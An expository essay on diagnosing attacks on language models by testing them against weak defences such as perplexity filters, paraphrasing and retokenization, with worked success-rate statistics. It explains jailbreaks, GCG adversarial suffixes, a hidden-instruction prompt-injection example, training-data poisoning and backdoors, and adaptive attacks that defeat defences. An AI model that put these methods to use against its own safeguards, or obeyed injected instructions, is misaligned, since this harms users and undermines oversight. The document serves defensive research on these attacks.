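# Testing attacks against imperfect defences to learn how the attacks work

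## Attacks, defences and what a test between them can show

A large language model (LLM) produces text by predicting what comes next. Companies train these models to refuse some requests. Attackers look for inputs that get around this training, or tamper with the data before training begins. Developers respond with defences, many of which a determined attacker can get past. A weak defence, one already known to fail against some attackers, may protect very little, but researchers can still use it to study an attack. The defence makes a specific change to the input or the training data, and if the attack then stops working, it probably relied on what the change removed.

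### Tokens, safety training and refusal

Before a model processes a text, software called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while a rare word is often split into several. For example, "cooking" might be one token or two, "cook" and "ing". The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given all the tokens so far. The system picks one, appends it and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

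*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) describes at least three stages in training such a model. The model first learns to predict text from a vast collection, much of it from the web. Developers then train it on examples of instructions and good answers, and after that on human judgements of its answers. Safety training happens mostly in the later stages. Developers show the model requests that it should decline, and it learns to refuse them, typically by apologising and then saying that it cannot help.

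This training covers a much narrower range of text than the first stage did, so a model may refuse a request in English but answer it in a language that the safety examples hardly covered. The training also seems to affect mainly the first few words of an answer. Anwar and colleagues report that models that had begun with a phrase of agreement tended to go on to comply. Many attacks therefore target only the opening words.

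### Four kinds of attack

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model answer a request it would normally refuse. For example, a publisher's AI assistant trained never to reveal the ending of a detective novel might refuse to name the murderer, but then supply the name when the reader claims to be staging a play in which a librarian reads the last chapter aloud. Some jailbreaks exploit gaps in safety training, for instance with rare languages or encoded text, and others use a persona or a social trick, as this reader did. People can read most of these and guess why they work.

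An adversarial suffix is harder to interpret. The attacker asks the plain question and appends a string found by a search program called an optimiser. The string often contains word fragments, bits of code and stray punctuation. The optimiser starts from an arbitrary string, tries many replacements for single tokens, keeps one that makes the desired opening of the model's reply more probable, and repeats the process. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that one well-known optimiser uses 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, for a suffix of only 20 tokens. Because no one designs the suffix, people can't tell which of its features matter by reading it.

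In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Suppose the reader asks the assistant to summarise a review of the novel, and the reviewer has hidden an instruction in the page for any model to finish with a recipe for turnip soup. If the summary ends with the recipe, the injection has worked. The model receives the user's request and the reviewer's page as one stream of tokens, with no reliable mark of which part has authority. Some authors also use the term "direct" prompt injection for cases where users themselves override an application developer's instructions. In what follows, "prompt injection" refers only to the hidden kind.

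Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker alters part of the training data so that the model acquires a behaviour its developer did not intend. Anwar and colleagues describe a harmless experiment in which some training documents stated that an AI named Pangolin answers questions in German. The trained model then wrote German when a user asked it to play Pangolin. An attacker could plant a description of harmful behaviour in the same way. If the behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, researchers call it a backdoor, and ordinary testing may never activate it.

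### Scoring an attack

The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. A model also answers some forbidden requests without any attack, so the attack effect is often more informative. This is the ASR minus the success rate of the same requests without the attack, under the same defence setting. If a model answers 60 of 100 forbidden requests with a suffix added and 10 without it, the ASR is 60% and the attack effect is 50 percentage points.

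Each test needs a judge to decide whether an attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a rule such as a list of refusal phrases, or another model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares six automatic judges on 100 pairs of prompts and responses, about half of them jailbreaks. Three experts labelled every pair and reached 95% agreement, so even experts sometimes disagree. The paper favours a judge that rarely mistakes a harmless response for a jailbreak, although a strict judge may lower the measured success rate of every attack.

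Judges can also err more on one kind of attack than on another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that an unreadable suffix may push a model into confused or invented answers, which common judges then count as successes, making the suffix look stronger than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) raises the same doubt about the literature on new attacks, where a higher ASR may come from a better attack or from a more easily fooled judge. Scores also depend on the number of attempts and how they are combined, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) treats separately from the judge's accuracy. Even with a perfect judge, an attacker who may try each request ten times and keep the best result will score higher than one who tries once.

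### What the attacker knows

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of these attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the model's internal parameters. A black-box attacker can do little more than send inputs and read outputs. A grey-box attacker falls in between and might, for instance, know the model's architecture but not its parameters.

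An attacker's access to a model can differ from their access to its defence. Anyone can download an open model and run an optimiser on it, but a company may put that same model behind a filter whose workings it keeps secret. Attackers also optimise suffixes on a model whose internals they can access, then try them on a model whose internals they cannot. These transfers often succeed, but researchers cannot yet predict which ones will.

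In a static test, the experimenter fixes the attack before applying the defence. An adaptive attack is redesigned or re-optimised with the defence in mind, and it can succeed far more often. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences with attacks fitted to each one, although the reported attack success rates for most of them had been near zero.

### What defences do

Published schemes classify defences differently. *SoK* (2025), a systematic survey of prompt security, separates detection, input processing and model training, whereas *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) uses six stages, from the training data to a final check on the answer. Grouping defences by what they act on is most useful for studying what an attack depends on, and it gives four relevant groups.

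Some defences detect a suspicious input and block it. The simplest is a perplexity filter. A scoring model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and for a text of N tokens

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i* | all earlier tokens) ).

A text's perplexity is 20 if every token has a probability of 1 in 20, and 5,000 if every token has a probability of 1 in 5,000. Gibberish has a much higher perplexity than fluent prose. The filter rejects any text whose perplexity is above a threshold that the defender chooses.

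Other defences alter the input and let it through. In the paraphrasing defence, a second model rewrites the text before the target model reads it, which should keep the meaning but change the exact wording. Retokenization keeps every character but splits the text into different tokens, so a person would notice no change.

A third group of defences changes the training data. The developer can filter out suspicious examples or have a model rewrite them, hoping to remove the poison.

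The last group of defences retrains the model. In adversarial training, the developer adds attacks to the training examples, paired with the responses the model should give, and hopes the model will also resist attacks it has not seen. Other defences inspect the model's answer. They can protect well, but blocking an answer gives little evidence about which feature of the input made the attack work.

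### Protecting and diagnosing

A developer can test a defence against an attack to find out whether the defence protects the system, and a researcher may use the same experiment to learn what the attack depends on. The results can be useful to the researcher even when they show that the defence works poorly.

Suppose the suffix gets 60 of 100 requests answered when the model has no defence. A perplexity filter placed in front of the model then blocks all 100 requests with the suffix and passes the same 100 without it. The attacker replaces the suffix with a fluent paragraph that has the same effect, and gets 55 answers with the filter running. The filter has failed as protection, but the first result still shows that the original attack used unlikely text, and that the unlikely part was the suffix, since the filter passed the requests without it.

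This does not show that the attack needed unlikely text. The filter blocked the messages before they reached the target model, so the test could not show how the model would have responded to a more fluent suffix. Finding that out would require searching for a fluent version of the same suffix and measuring whether it kept its effect. The attacker's new paragraph does not settle the question either, because the paragraph may work by persuasion and the suffix by some quirk of particular tokens.

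The two questions also come apart in the other direction. A system that refuses every message stops every jailbreak, and nobody learns anything about jailbreaks from it. For diagnosis a defence has to be selective, removing one property of the attack and leaving the rest of the situation as it was. The common defences do this with varying precision:

| Defence | What it acts on | What a test can ask about the attack |
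|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Unlikely text | Does the attack contain text that a scoring model finds improbable? |
| Paraphrasing | Exact wording | Does the attack survive when only its meaning remains? |
| Retokenization | Division into tokens | Does the attack rely on particular tokens? |
| Filtering training data | Examples that stand out | Can a filter tell the poison from ordinary data? |
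| Rewriting training data | Wording of the examples | Does the poison lie in the phrasing or in the content? |
| Adversarial training | The model's response to known attacks | Does the attack resemble those the model has trained on? |

Claims of protection and diagnosis should also use different kinds of test. A claim of protection must be tested against an adaptive attacker, because real attackers adapt. Diagnosis often begins with a static test, because an experimenter who changes the attack and the defence together cannot tell which change moved the ASR. Anwar and colleagues say that attacks help researchers understand a model's problems, while defences help eliminate or conceal them. In diagnostic testing, defences also help researchers understand those problems, though researchers disagree about how far to trust a defence that fails.

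### The baseline study of 2023

In September 2023, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues brought these simple defences to language models in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They took the standard categories of defence from a decade of work on image classifiers and tried a plain version of each on text, without claiming to have invented a strong defence. They used a perplexity filter for detection, paraphrasing and retokenization for preprocessing the input, and further training on harmful requests for adversarial training.

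Zou and colleagues had published the attack that July. Its optimiser, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), chooses promising token replacements using the model's gradients, which indicate how a change in the input would change the output. It then tests a random selection of those replacements. Jain and colleagues used it to build a 20-token suffix over 500 steps, optimising on two open models at once, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. The "7B" stands for seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They also tested whether the suffixes transferred to other models of about that size, including Falcon-7B-Instruct and MPT-7B-Chat.

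Jain and colleagues limited the attacker to the computation that Zou and colleagues had used, 513,000 model evaluations spread over the two models. They deliberately departed from research on images, which usually limits how far an attacker may alter a picture so that a person won't notice. They argued that nobody checks the text that goes into a chatbot, so a suffix can look as strange as the attacker likes, and the realistic limit is computation. They estimated that such attacks already took five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images.

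Computing time also limited the retraining experiment. A single suffix could take hours to compute, even on several graphics processors, so the team could not use the usual method of generating fresh attacks at every training step. Instead, they mixed in harmful prompts that people had written during earlier safety tests. The model was therefore never retrained on optimised suffixes, and the experiment only approximated proper adversarial training.

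The judge was crude. It counted an attempt as successful if the response contained none of about thirty phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". A rambling non-answer could therefore count as a success, while a fully compliant answer counted as a failure if it included the word "illegal". The team also ran each input defence on everyday instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general helpfulness, to see how much the defence worsened answers for ordinary users.

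These results are now dated. The models were small even for 2023, and the encouraging results for filtering and preprocessing came from tests against one optimiser with a fixed budget. Jain and colleagues attributed much of the defences' success to the weakness of the text optimisers then available, and left open whether better ones would come. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues still found gradient-based attacks on text unreliable. They recommended reinforcement learning, other kinds of automated search and human attackers, all of which work directly on the text.

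## The argument for and against testing with flawed defences

The case for learning about an attack from a defence that other attackers can defeat has three premises:

1. A defence changes some known property of the input.
2. If the attack effect falls while everything else stays fixed, the attack relied on that property or on something the defence removed with it.
3. This remains true even if a different attack could defeat the defence.

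Comparing a defence's input with its output shows what the defence changes. It is harder to infer what the attack relied on, because the defence leaves so much unchanged. A result for one attack under one defence remains true even if someone finds a better attack.

Research on image classifiers offers a small example. An adversarial example is an input, here a picture, altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten proposed methods for catching such pictures. One did little more than blur the picture, replacing each pixel with the average of the three-by-three square around it. Blurring undid 80% of the adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner had made without taking it into account. When they treated the blur as another layer of the classifier and attacked the combination, the new adversarial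 examples needed, on average, no more alteration than the earlier ones.

The blur was therefore worthless as protection, but the original pictures had still depended on something that averaging destroyed, though it is less clear what. The classifier had only just mislabelled these low-confidence examples, so perhaps almost any disturbance would have restored the correct label. To tell whether the pictures relied on fine detail or were fragile in general, an experimenter would have to disturb them equally in some other way and compare the results. The same doubt arises when a suffix stops working after paraphrasing.

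### Is there anything left to learn?

Researchers in computer vision place little value on a defence that fails against an attacker who knows everything about it. Jain and colleagues thought this was because there was "nothing left to learn" from such defences in vision, where simple optimisers quickly overcome even complicated objectives, such as fooling a classifier and a detector at once. The text optimisers of 2023 struggled to do the same against a perplexity filter. Until people understood these optimisers better, Jain and colleagues saw value in studying simple defences for language models.

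As of 2026, this reason only partly holds. Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers no longer have to wait for better gradient-based optimisers. It now seems much less likely that simple defences that proved weak for images will prove strong for language models.

Jain and colleagues were mainly interested in the defences and the optimisers. A researcher who wants to know what an attack depends on has other things to learn, and there will still be more to learn as optimisers improve. The standard attack on an image classifier is a small numerical change to the pixels, but attacks on language models include personas, unreadable suffixes, rare languages and instructions hidden in web pages. Reinforcement learning and human ingenuity keep producing new kinds, and each raises the question of why it works.

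Researchers learn little about attacks from some flawed defences. Nasr and colleagues attacked several defences that consist of extra instructions in the model's prompt, and saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that succeeded with and without them. If the same types of attack succeed either way, the defence cannot help researchers distinguish between them.

### What critics of static tests object to

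Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call an evaluation against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". They say that resisting an attacker who doesn't know about the defence is a bare minimum and in no way suggests that the defence will withstand further attacks. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their 2017 tests solely to show that some detectors failed even then. The 2019 paper reports that they regret not making this purpose explicit, and it discourages others from citing their work to support such tests.

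These remarks come from a guide to evaluating defences, though taken alone they seem to rule out most diagnostic testing. The paper lists three common reasons to evaluate a defence: to stop a real adversary, to find out how badly a system can fail in the worst case, and to measure how far machines fall short of human abilities. Carlini and colleagues say their argument applies to all three, because each requires an estimate of the defence's maximum vulnerability. A static test can't provide that, since a better attack may exist.

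Researchers can learn what an existing attack depends on without finding the strongest possible attack. If paraphrasing removes the effect of a particular suffix, that result still holds for that suffix even if someone later finds a stronger one. The guide itself recommends using flawed defences for one purpose, to check that a new attack works at all. It advises trying the attack on defences that others have already broken or on a model deliberately built to be insecure.

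Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) make an equally narrow criticism in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They defeated thirteen published defences, almost all of which had come with adaptive tests. Their main goal was to judge whether those tests were adequate, and they say explicitly that they are not claiming the defence techniques have no merit. They also complain that papers on broken defences typically show only the attack that succeeded, without saying which others failed. Those failures are useful to a researcher studying attacks because each one is a version that the defence stopped.

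### When the optimiser fails instead of the attack

Part of the criticism does apply to claims about attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients". An optimiser attacking a classifier follows the gradient step by step towards a picture that the classifier mislabels. If the defence makes the gradient missing, wrong, random, or too large or small to use, the search gets stuck, although such pictures may still exist. Athalye and colleagues got around this obstruction, defeating six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

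One of the defences transformed each picture before classification, for instance by cropping it, compressing it as a JPEG file or rebuilding it from patches of clean images. These transformations resemble paraphrasing because they change an input's details but keep its content. In the original tests, the best versions kept the classifier's accuracy above 60% under the strongest attack.

JPEG compression gives an optimiser no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues therefore ran the compression normally when computing the classifier's output, but treated it as if it left the picture unchanged when computing the gradient. For random transformations, they averaged the gradient over many samples. These attacks reduced accuracy under the strongest of the defences to zero. Adversarial pictures can therefore survive such transformations, contrary to what someone might have concluded from the earlier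 tests.

A test on a language model risks the same mistake only if the search for a suffix runs with the defence in place. In a static test, the search finishes before the defence is added, so the defence can't have blocked it. If the finished suffix works on the undefended model but not after paraphrasing, the attack failed because paraphrasing changed the suffix.

The risk returns when the experimenter runs the search again with the defence in place. Suppose an optimiser looks for a suffix that prevents refusal and also has low perplexity, and it finds none. Such a suffix may not exist, or the optimiser may have been too weak to find it. Gradient-based search on text is still unreliable, so the failed search would be poor evidence that the attack needs unlikely text.

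Athalye and colleagues list several signs of a blocked search. One is that an attacker without access to the model's internals does better than one with full access, although the extra knowledge should only help. They saw this with a defence that recodes the brightness of each pixel as a row of ones and zeros. The full-access attack in the original tests left the classifier 80% accurate, while pictures made using a different model reduced its accuracy to 67%. With text, similarly, if people can write a fluent replacement for the suffix when the optimiser could not find one, the failure is stronger evidence of the optimiser's limits than of the attack's.

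### A detector that responded to the edges of pictures

A defence can also respond to an accidental feature of the test data. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a detector based on principal component analysis, which describes each picture as a combination of patterns, ordered by how much of the variation among ordinary pictures they explain. They reported that the late, minor patterns had unusual weight in adversarial pictures.

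Carlini and Wagner reproduced the result on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. The makers of MNIST had centred each digit on a larger grid, so the pixels around the border are almost always zero. The last 74 of the 784 patterns lay mainly on that border and explained almost none of the variation among ordinary digits. The detector responded to the attack's changes to border pixels. Carlini and Wagner repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, and found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial pictures.

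The detector had correctly separated two groups of digits without showing that adversarial pictures needed the minor patterns. Another of the ten defences allowed a more direct test because it discarded all but the first K patterns before classification, so an attacker could use only the major ones. If adversarial pictures relied on minor patterns, attackers would have to alter the pictures much more.

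Carlini and Wagner trained 26 classifiers with different values of K. The most resistant kept 25 patterns, and fooling it took nearly three times as much alteration as fooling the version that kept all 784. However, these classifiers had a simple design, and even the best of them was easier to fool than almost any unprotected convolutional network, the standard design for images. Adding the same reduction to a convolutional network did not make it more robust. Any reliance on minor patterns was therefore specific to the simpler classifiers, and testing only those would have wrongly suggested that the attack relied on such patterns in general.

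Another detector used the classifier's internal representation of a picture to estimate how probable the picture was, and flagged improbable ones, much as a perplexity filter does. It caught adversarial digits, but on CIFAR-10 it scored the adversarial version as more probable than the original 80% of the time, so an attack that looks improbable in one setting may not in another.

Both cases show how a diagnostic test can mislead, but they also support testing with flawed defences. Carlini and Wagner chose these detectors partly to learn which properties are intrinsic to adversarial examples and which come only from existing attack methods. After breaking all ten, they concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial images from ordinary ones. They learned this from defences that did not work, partly by adapting attacks to each detector and partly by repeating a static test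 on a second set of images.

### Side effects

Defences rarely change only one property. In the paraphrasing test by Jain and colleagues, ChatGPT rewrote the requests, but sometimes it recognised a request as harmful and refused. With paraphrasing, the attack on Alpaca-7B succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 95% for the same requests with neither attack nor defence. The defence both changed the wording and added a second safety-trained model, so a fall in the attack success rate could reflect either.

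Retokenization had the opposite side effect on another model, Vicuna-7B. Without any suffix, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 6% to 11%, apparently because the model had learned to refuse requests only in their usual tokens. With the suffix, the rate fell from 79% to 52%. This drop of 27 percentage points in the ASR understates how much retokenization weakened the suffix, because the attack effect, which is the difference between the rates with and without the suffix, fell by 32 points, from 73 to 41.

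Measuring the attack effect removes any side effect that changes both success rates equally. It doesn't remove one that depends on the suffix, as would happen if the paraphrasing model refused more often when a request came with gibberish. As a check for image defences, Carlini and colleagues suggest removing the parts meant to provide security and attacking what remains. If the attack still fails, the remaining parts are probably interfering with it. For paraphrasing, the experimenter could keep the second model but tell it to copy each prompt exactly. If the suffix fails even when the copy is perfect, something other than rewording is the cause.

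The premise about reliance already allows for a defence that removes more than the property of interest, since it covers everything the defence removed. This makes the argument safer but its conclusion less informative. For example, the finding that a suffix relied on its wording, or on something else that paraphrasing changed, is modest until further tests narrow it down.

### From one attack to a family of attacks

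A result for one suffix may not hold for all suffixes, let alone all jailbreaks. Athalye and colleagues found a similar problem with local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a number calculated from the distances between an input and its nearest neighbours. Ma and colleagues had proposed LID to characterise adversarial pictures, not as a defence, although they argued that a detector based on it would be hard to evade. Pictures from existing attacks had a markedly higher LID than ordinary ones.

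Athalye and colleagues then made adversarial pictures that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered pictures. The team questioned whether a high LID was fundamental to all adversarial examples or "a by-product of certain attacks". This criticism concerns a claim about the attacks themselves, which is separate from whether the detector protected anything.

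The best reply is to limit the claim to the attacks tested, then test more of them. Athalye and colleagues made their high-confidence pictures without using any information about the detector, so another non-adaptive test was enough to expose the overgeneralisation. For suffixes, testing more attacks means repeating the test on suffixes made with different starting strings, optimisers and target models. No fixed number of suffixes would settle the question for the whole family, but agreement among varied suffixes is stronger evidence than agreement among near copies.

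### Effort

Some may object that researchers should spend their time building stronger defences. The strength of this objection depends on how much work the diagnostic test takes. A static test with a perplexity filter needs an existing attack, a scoring model and a threshold. Elaborate defences take more work to study. Carlini and colleagues report that the 2018 team spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as evaluating them.

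A shortage of proposed defences also seems unlikely to be holding the field back. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted only one paper re-evaluating existing defences for every ten papers on defences. *Position* (2025), which argues that research on attacks against language models is making no progress, calls the current problems less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than earlier ones. If researchers can't tell whether a new defence is an improvement, a better understanding of attacks may be more useful than another proposal. However, diagnostic tests are also hard to evaluate, because they rely on the same judges and success rates. The objection is also a strong one against a study that tests a complicated defence and learns only that it is weak.

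### The minimum-bar argument

Weak defences can also help people judge how much an attack matters. According to the minimum-bar argument, an attack that the simplest defence stops is a smaller practical threat than one that gets through, because developers can block it easily. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) sets a similar standard for attacks on real objects such as software, requiring attack designers to specify which ordinary processing the attack should survive, such as image compression or the pruning of code. The paper also describes an earlier method of altering apps that left traces simple checks could detect. By the same reasoning, a jailbreak paper that tests only undefended models may overstate the danger.

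The argument assumes that developers will use the defence that needs little compute. Jain and colleagues tested perplexity filters that flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts, which they considered too many to discard. Such a filter may be impractical even though it takes almost no compute to run. It might be acceptable if flagged prompts went to a second check instead of being rejected.

The argument also assumes that attackers cannot easily repair the attack, and researchers disagree about whether the computation required should count as an obstacle. Jain and colleagues consider computation the attacker's realistic limit, so they see value in a defence that greatly increases the computation an attack needs. Athalye and colleagues consider artificial limits on computation meaningless, and argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to defeat is no more robust than one that takes one second.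 Nasr and colleagues similarly do not consider a defence truly secure if a cluster of processors can overcome it in a day.

Some of this disagreement is about how much a defence slows an attack and who is attacking. A defence that lengthens an attack from one second to ten will deter nobody, but one that lengthens it from several hours on expensive processors to several weeks might stop a casual attacker, though not a well-funded one. Even then, if a repaired suffix works on many requests, only one person has to run the search, and everyone else can copy the result.

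## How to design the test and read a change in success rate

A diagnostic test takes four success rates. The experimenter runs the same requests on the same model with and without the attack, once with no defence and once with the defence in place:

| | No defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | A0 | Ad |
| **No attack** | B0 | Bd |

The attack effect is E0 = A0 − B0 without the defence and Ed = Ad − Bd with it. The retained share, Ed / E0, is the fraction of the attack effect that remains under the defence. At 100% the defence has not reduced the effect, and at 0% it has removed it completely.

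Comparing only A0 with Ad can mislead, because a defence may also change how often the model answers plain requests, as retokenization did with Vicuna.

All four measurements need the same number of attempts per request. Chu and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 supposedly forbidden requests, once each and with no attack, and counted 31% as successes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports that when the same model got fifty tries at each request, with more randomness in its answers, at least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The two experiments used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. So if an attack gets fifty tries per request, the no-attack baseline should too.

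Some of those 160 requests were harmless, such as a question about using adult dating apps. A model will probably answer that question with or without an attack, so including it raises both success rates and provides no information about the attack. An experimenter can drop requests that the model answers anyway, but should identify them in a separate run from the one that measures B0. Otherwise, requests that the model refused only by chance stay in the sample, and B0 comes out too low.

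### Splitting tokens at random

The retokenization experiment by Jain and colleagues is a good example because they published all four rates for three models. Their method relies on how byte pair encoding (BPE), a common type of tokenizer, builds tokens.

The developer of a BPE tokenizer starts with single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a large collection of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. Repeating this thousands of times produces a vocabulary and a ranked list of merges. To tokenize a new word, the software splits it into characters and keeps applying the highest-ranked merge until none applies. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) gives the example of "unrelated", in which the software first joins "r" and "e", then "a" and "t", then "e" and "d", and continues until the whole word is one token.

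BPE-dropout randomizes this procedure by ignoring each available merge with probability *p* at each step. "Unrelated" may then be split into "un", "rel" and "ated", or "un", "relat" and "ed". With *p* = 0 the result is the ordinary tokenization, and with *p* = 1 every character is a separate token.

Provilkov and colleagues designed the method to train translation models on several ways of splitting each word. They usually set *p* to 0.1 during training and used ordinary tokenization afterwards. Jain and colleagues instead applied the method to the inputs of finished models, with *p* as high as 0.8. They suspected that adversarial suffixes exploit particular combinations of tokens, which random splitting would break up. They also expected it to have little effect on ordinary requests, because the models had probably learned to handle broken words from misspellings in their training data.

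Retokenization is an unusually selective defence because it changes how a string is split into tokens but not the string itself. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) uses the same property to study ordinary inputs. Since the string is the same, any difference in the model's behaviour must come from the split. A paraphrase also changes the string, so its effect can't be attributed to the split alone.

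### One suffix attack on three models

Jain and colleagues tested the two models on which they had optimised the attack, Vicuna and Guanaco, along with Falcon, which has a different vocabulary. Because the splits are random, they averaged four runs. Of the dropout rates they tried, 0.4 worked best against the attack on Vicuna and Guanaco. The table gives the results at that rate, with the attack effects and retained shares calculated from them:

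| Model | A0 | B0 | E0 | Ad | Bd | Ed | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 6% | 73 points | 52% | 11% | 41 points | 56% |
| Guanaco | 95% | 31% | 64 points | 52% | 33% | 19 points | 30% |
| Falcon | 70% | 78% | −8 points | 78% | 73% | 5 points | meaningless |

With retokenization, the suffix raises the attack's success rate by 41 points on Vicuna but only 19 on Guanaco. The attack succeeds 52% of the time on both models, but Vicuna already answers 11% of the plain requests and Guanaco 33%. The suffix seems to have relied partly on its particular tokens on both models, and more heavily on Guanaco.

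The suffix may have had less room to raise the success rate on Guanaco, which already answered 31% of the plain requests with no defence. Dividing each effect by the share of plain requests that the model refuses in the same setting adjusts for this. On that scale, the suffix's strength falls from 78% to 46% on Vicuna and from 93% to 28% on Guanaco when the defence is added. The suffix therefore retains 59% of its strength on Vicuna and 31% on Guanaco, almost the same shares as before.

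The ratio is meaningless when the suffix doesn't raise the success rate in the undefended model. Falcon answered 78% of the plain requests and only 70% of those with the suffix, so there was no attack effect for retokenization to remove, and dividing 5 by −8 gives a retained share of −63%. A very small positive E0 is nearly as bad, because an error of a few points in either effect can then change the ratio greatly. Alpaca-7B, from the paraphrasing test, has this problem, since it answered 95% of the plain requests and the suffix raised that by only one point.

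The ratio can also fail when E0 is large. If a defence makes the model answer nearly every plain request, Bd approaches 100% and the attack can barely raise the success rate, so Ed falls close to zero even if the attack is as strong as ever. Experimenters should therefore publish all four rates along with the retained share.

### How much could be chance?

With N independent requests and an observed success rate *p* (here a rate, not the dropout probability), the standard error is

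SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / N ).

A success rate of 52% on 100 requests has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 42% to 62%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many requests.

An attack effect is less certain than a single rate, because it has two sources of error. If the rates are independent, its standard error is

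SE(E) = √( A(1 − A)/N + B(1 − B)/N ).

Assuming 100 requests for each rate, Guanaco's defended effect of 19 points has a standard error of about 7 points, so the interval runs from roughly 6 to 32. Falcon's undefended effect of −8 points has an interval from −20 to 4. The suffix may therefore have had no effect on Falcon, so there is no need to explain why it would make the model more cautious. Averaging four runs reduces the noise from random splitting, but not the uncertainty from having only 100 requests.

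These formulas are approximations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests in which they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when no attack or every attack succeeds. If a filter stops all 100 attacks, for example, the standard error is zero, which would mean the true success rate must be exactly zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is almost as easy to compute. For 0 successes in 100 attempts, it runs from 0 to about 3.7%.

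The retained share needs another method because it is a ratio. Bowyer and colleagues use simulation for a different ratio, and their approach also works here. For each of the four rates, a computer draws a plausible true value from a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures. It calculates the retained share from the four values, repeats this a few thousand times and reports the middle 95% of the results. A rough hand calculation, which is adequate as long as E0 is well above zero, puts the retained share at about 39% to 73% for Vicuna and 8% to 51% for Guanaco. The gap between the two models is 26 points, with a standard error of about 14, which suggests but does not establish that the suffix relied more on its tokens on Guanaco.

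Experimenters can often get a more precise estimate, without running more tests, by comparing results request by request. Some requests are easier than others, and when the same requests are tested with and without the suffix, much of that variation cancels out. If the suffix never makes Guanaco refuse a request it would otherwise have answered, then it changes the outcome for 19 requests in 100, and the standard error of the defended effect falls from about 7 points to about 4. This calculation requires the outcome for each request, which papers rarely publish.

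None of these intervals allows for differences between suffixes. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes on one small model, each optimised for a single request, and found that they varied in strength. Testing one suffix on 1,000 requests measures that suffix precisely but gives little information about how another would perform. Testing ten suffixes on 100 requests each also produces 1,000 outcomes, but outcomes from the same suffix tend to be similar, so the experimenter should not treat them all as independent.

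### Controls

A positive control is an attack that the defence is known to stop. It matters most when a new attack appears to survive the defence. Suppose an experimenter finds that a persuasive paragraph works just as well with retokenization as without it. The paragraph may not depend on particular tokens, or a mistake in the code may have left the dropout rate at zero. Running the old suffix on Vicuna in the same set-up would help to distinguish these explanations. If its success rate falls from about 79% to about 52%, the defence is working. Falcon would be useless for this check because the suffix had no effect on it even without the defence.

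An attack may fail only because it was fragile, like the low-confidence pictures that blurring corrected. A random-change control checks for this by disturbing the attack about as much as the defence does, without targeting the property under test. Studies of poisoned training data can use a similar control by removing as many examples at random as the defence removes.

For retokenization, the experimenter could split only the request's tokens in one run and only the suffix's tokens in another. If splitting the request weakens the attack as much as splitting the suffix does, the attack is not especially sensitive to how the suffix is tokenized. The experimenter should count the splits and match them across the two runs, because a fixed dropout rate does not guarantee similar numbers. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) points out that the number of splits BPE-dropout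 produces depends on the text and the merges available in it. A suffix full of word fragments could therefore be split more or less than the plain English before it.

Other controls change the attack and leave the defence out. Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, used GCG to attack models that compare two answers and choose the better one. They appended a suffix to one answer and counted a success if the model switched its verdict to that answer. On two models with about three billion parameters each, they obtained these results:

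| Text appended to the answer | Success rate on the two models |
|---|---|
| Random text of the same length | 1.2% and 1.5% |
| Tokens of successful suffixes in shuffled order | 2.8% and 3.1% |
| Optimised suffix | 31.2% and 32.4% |

The random text rules out the possibility that any extra text of that length makes the model switch. The shuffled suffixes contain the same tokens as the originals but almost never work, so the attack depends on the order of its tokens. Maloyan and colleagues suggest that the tokens also have some effect regardless of order, because the shuffled suffixes did slightly better than random text. The difference is only 1.6 points on each model, which is too small to be strong evidence without knowing the number of attempts.

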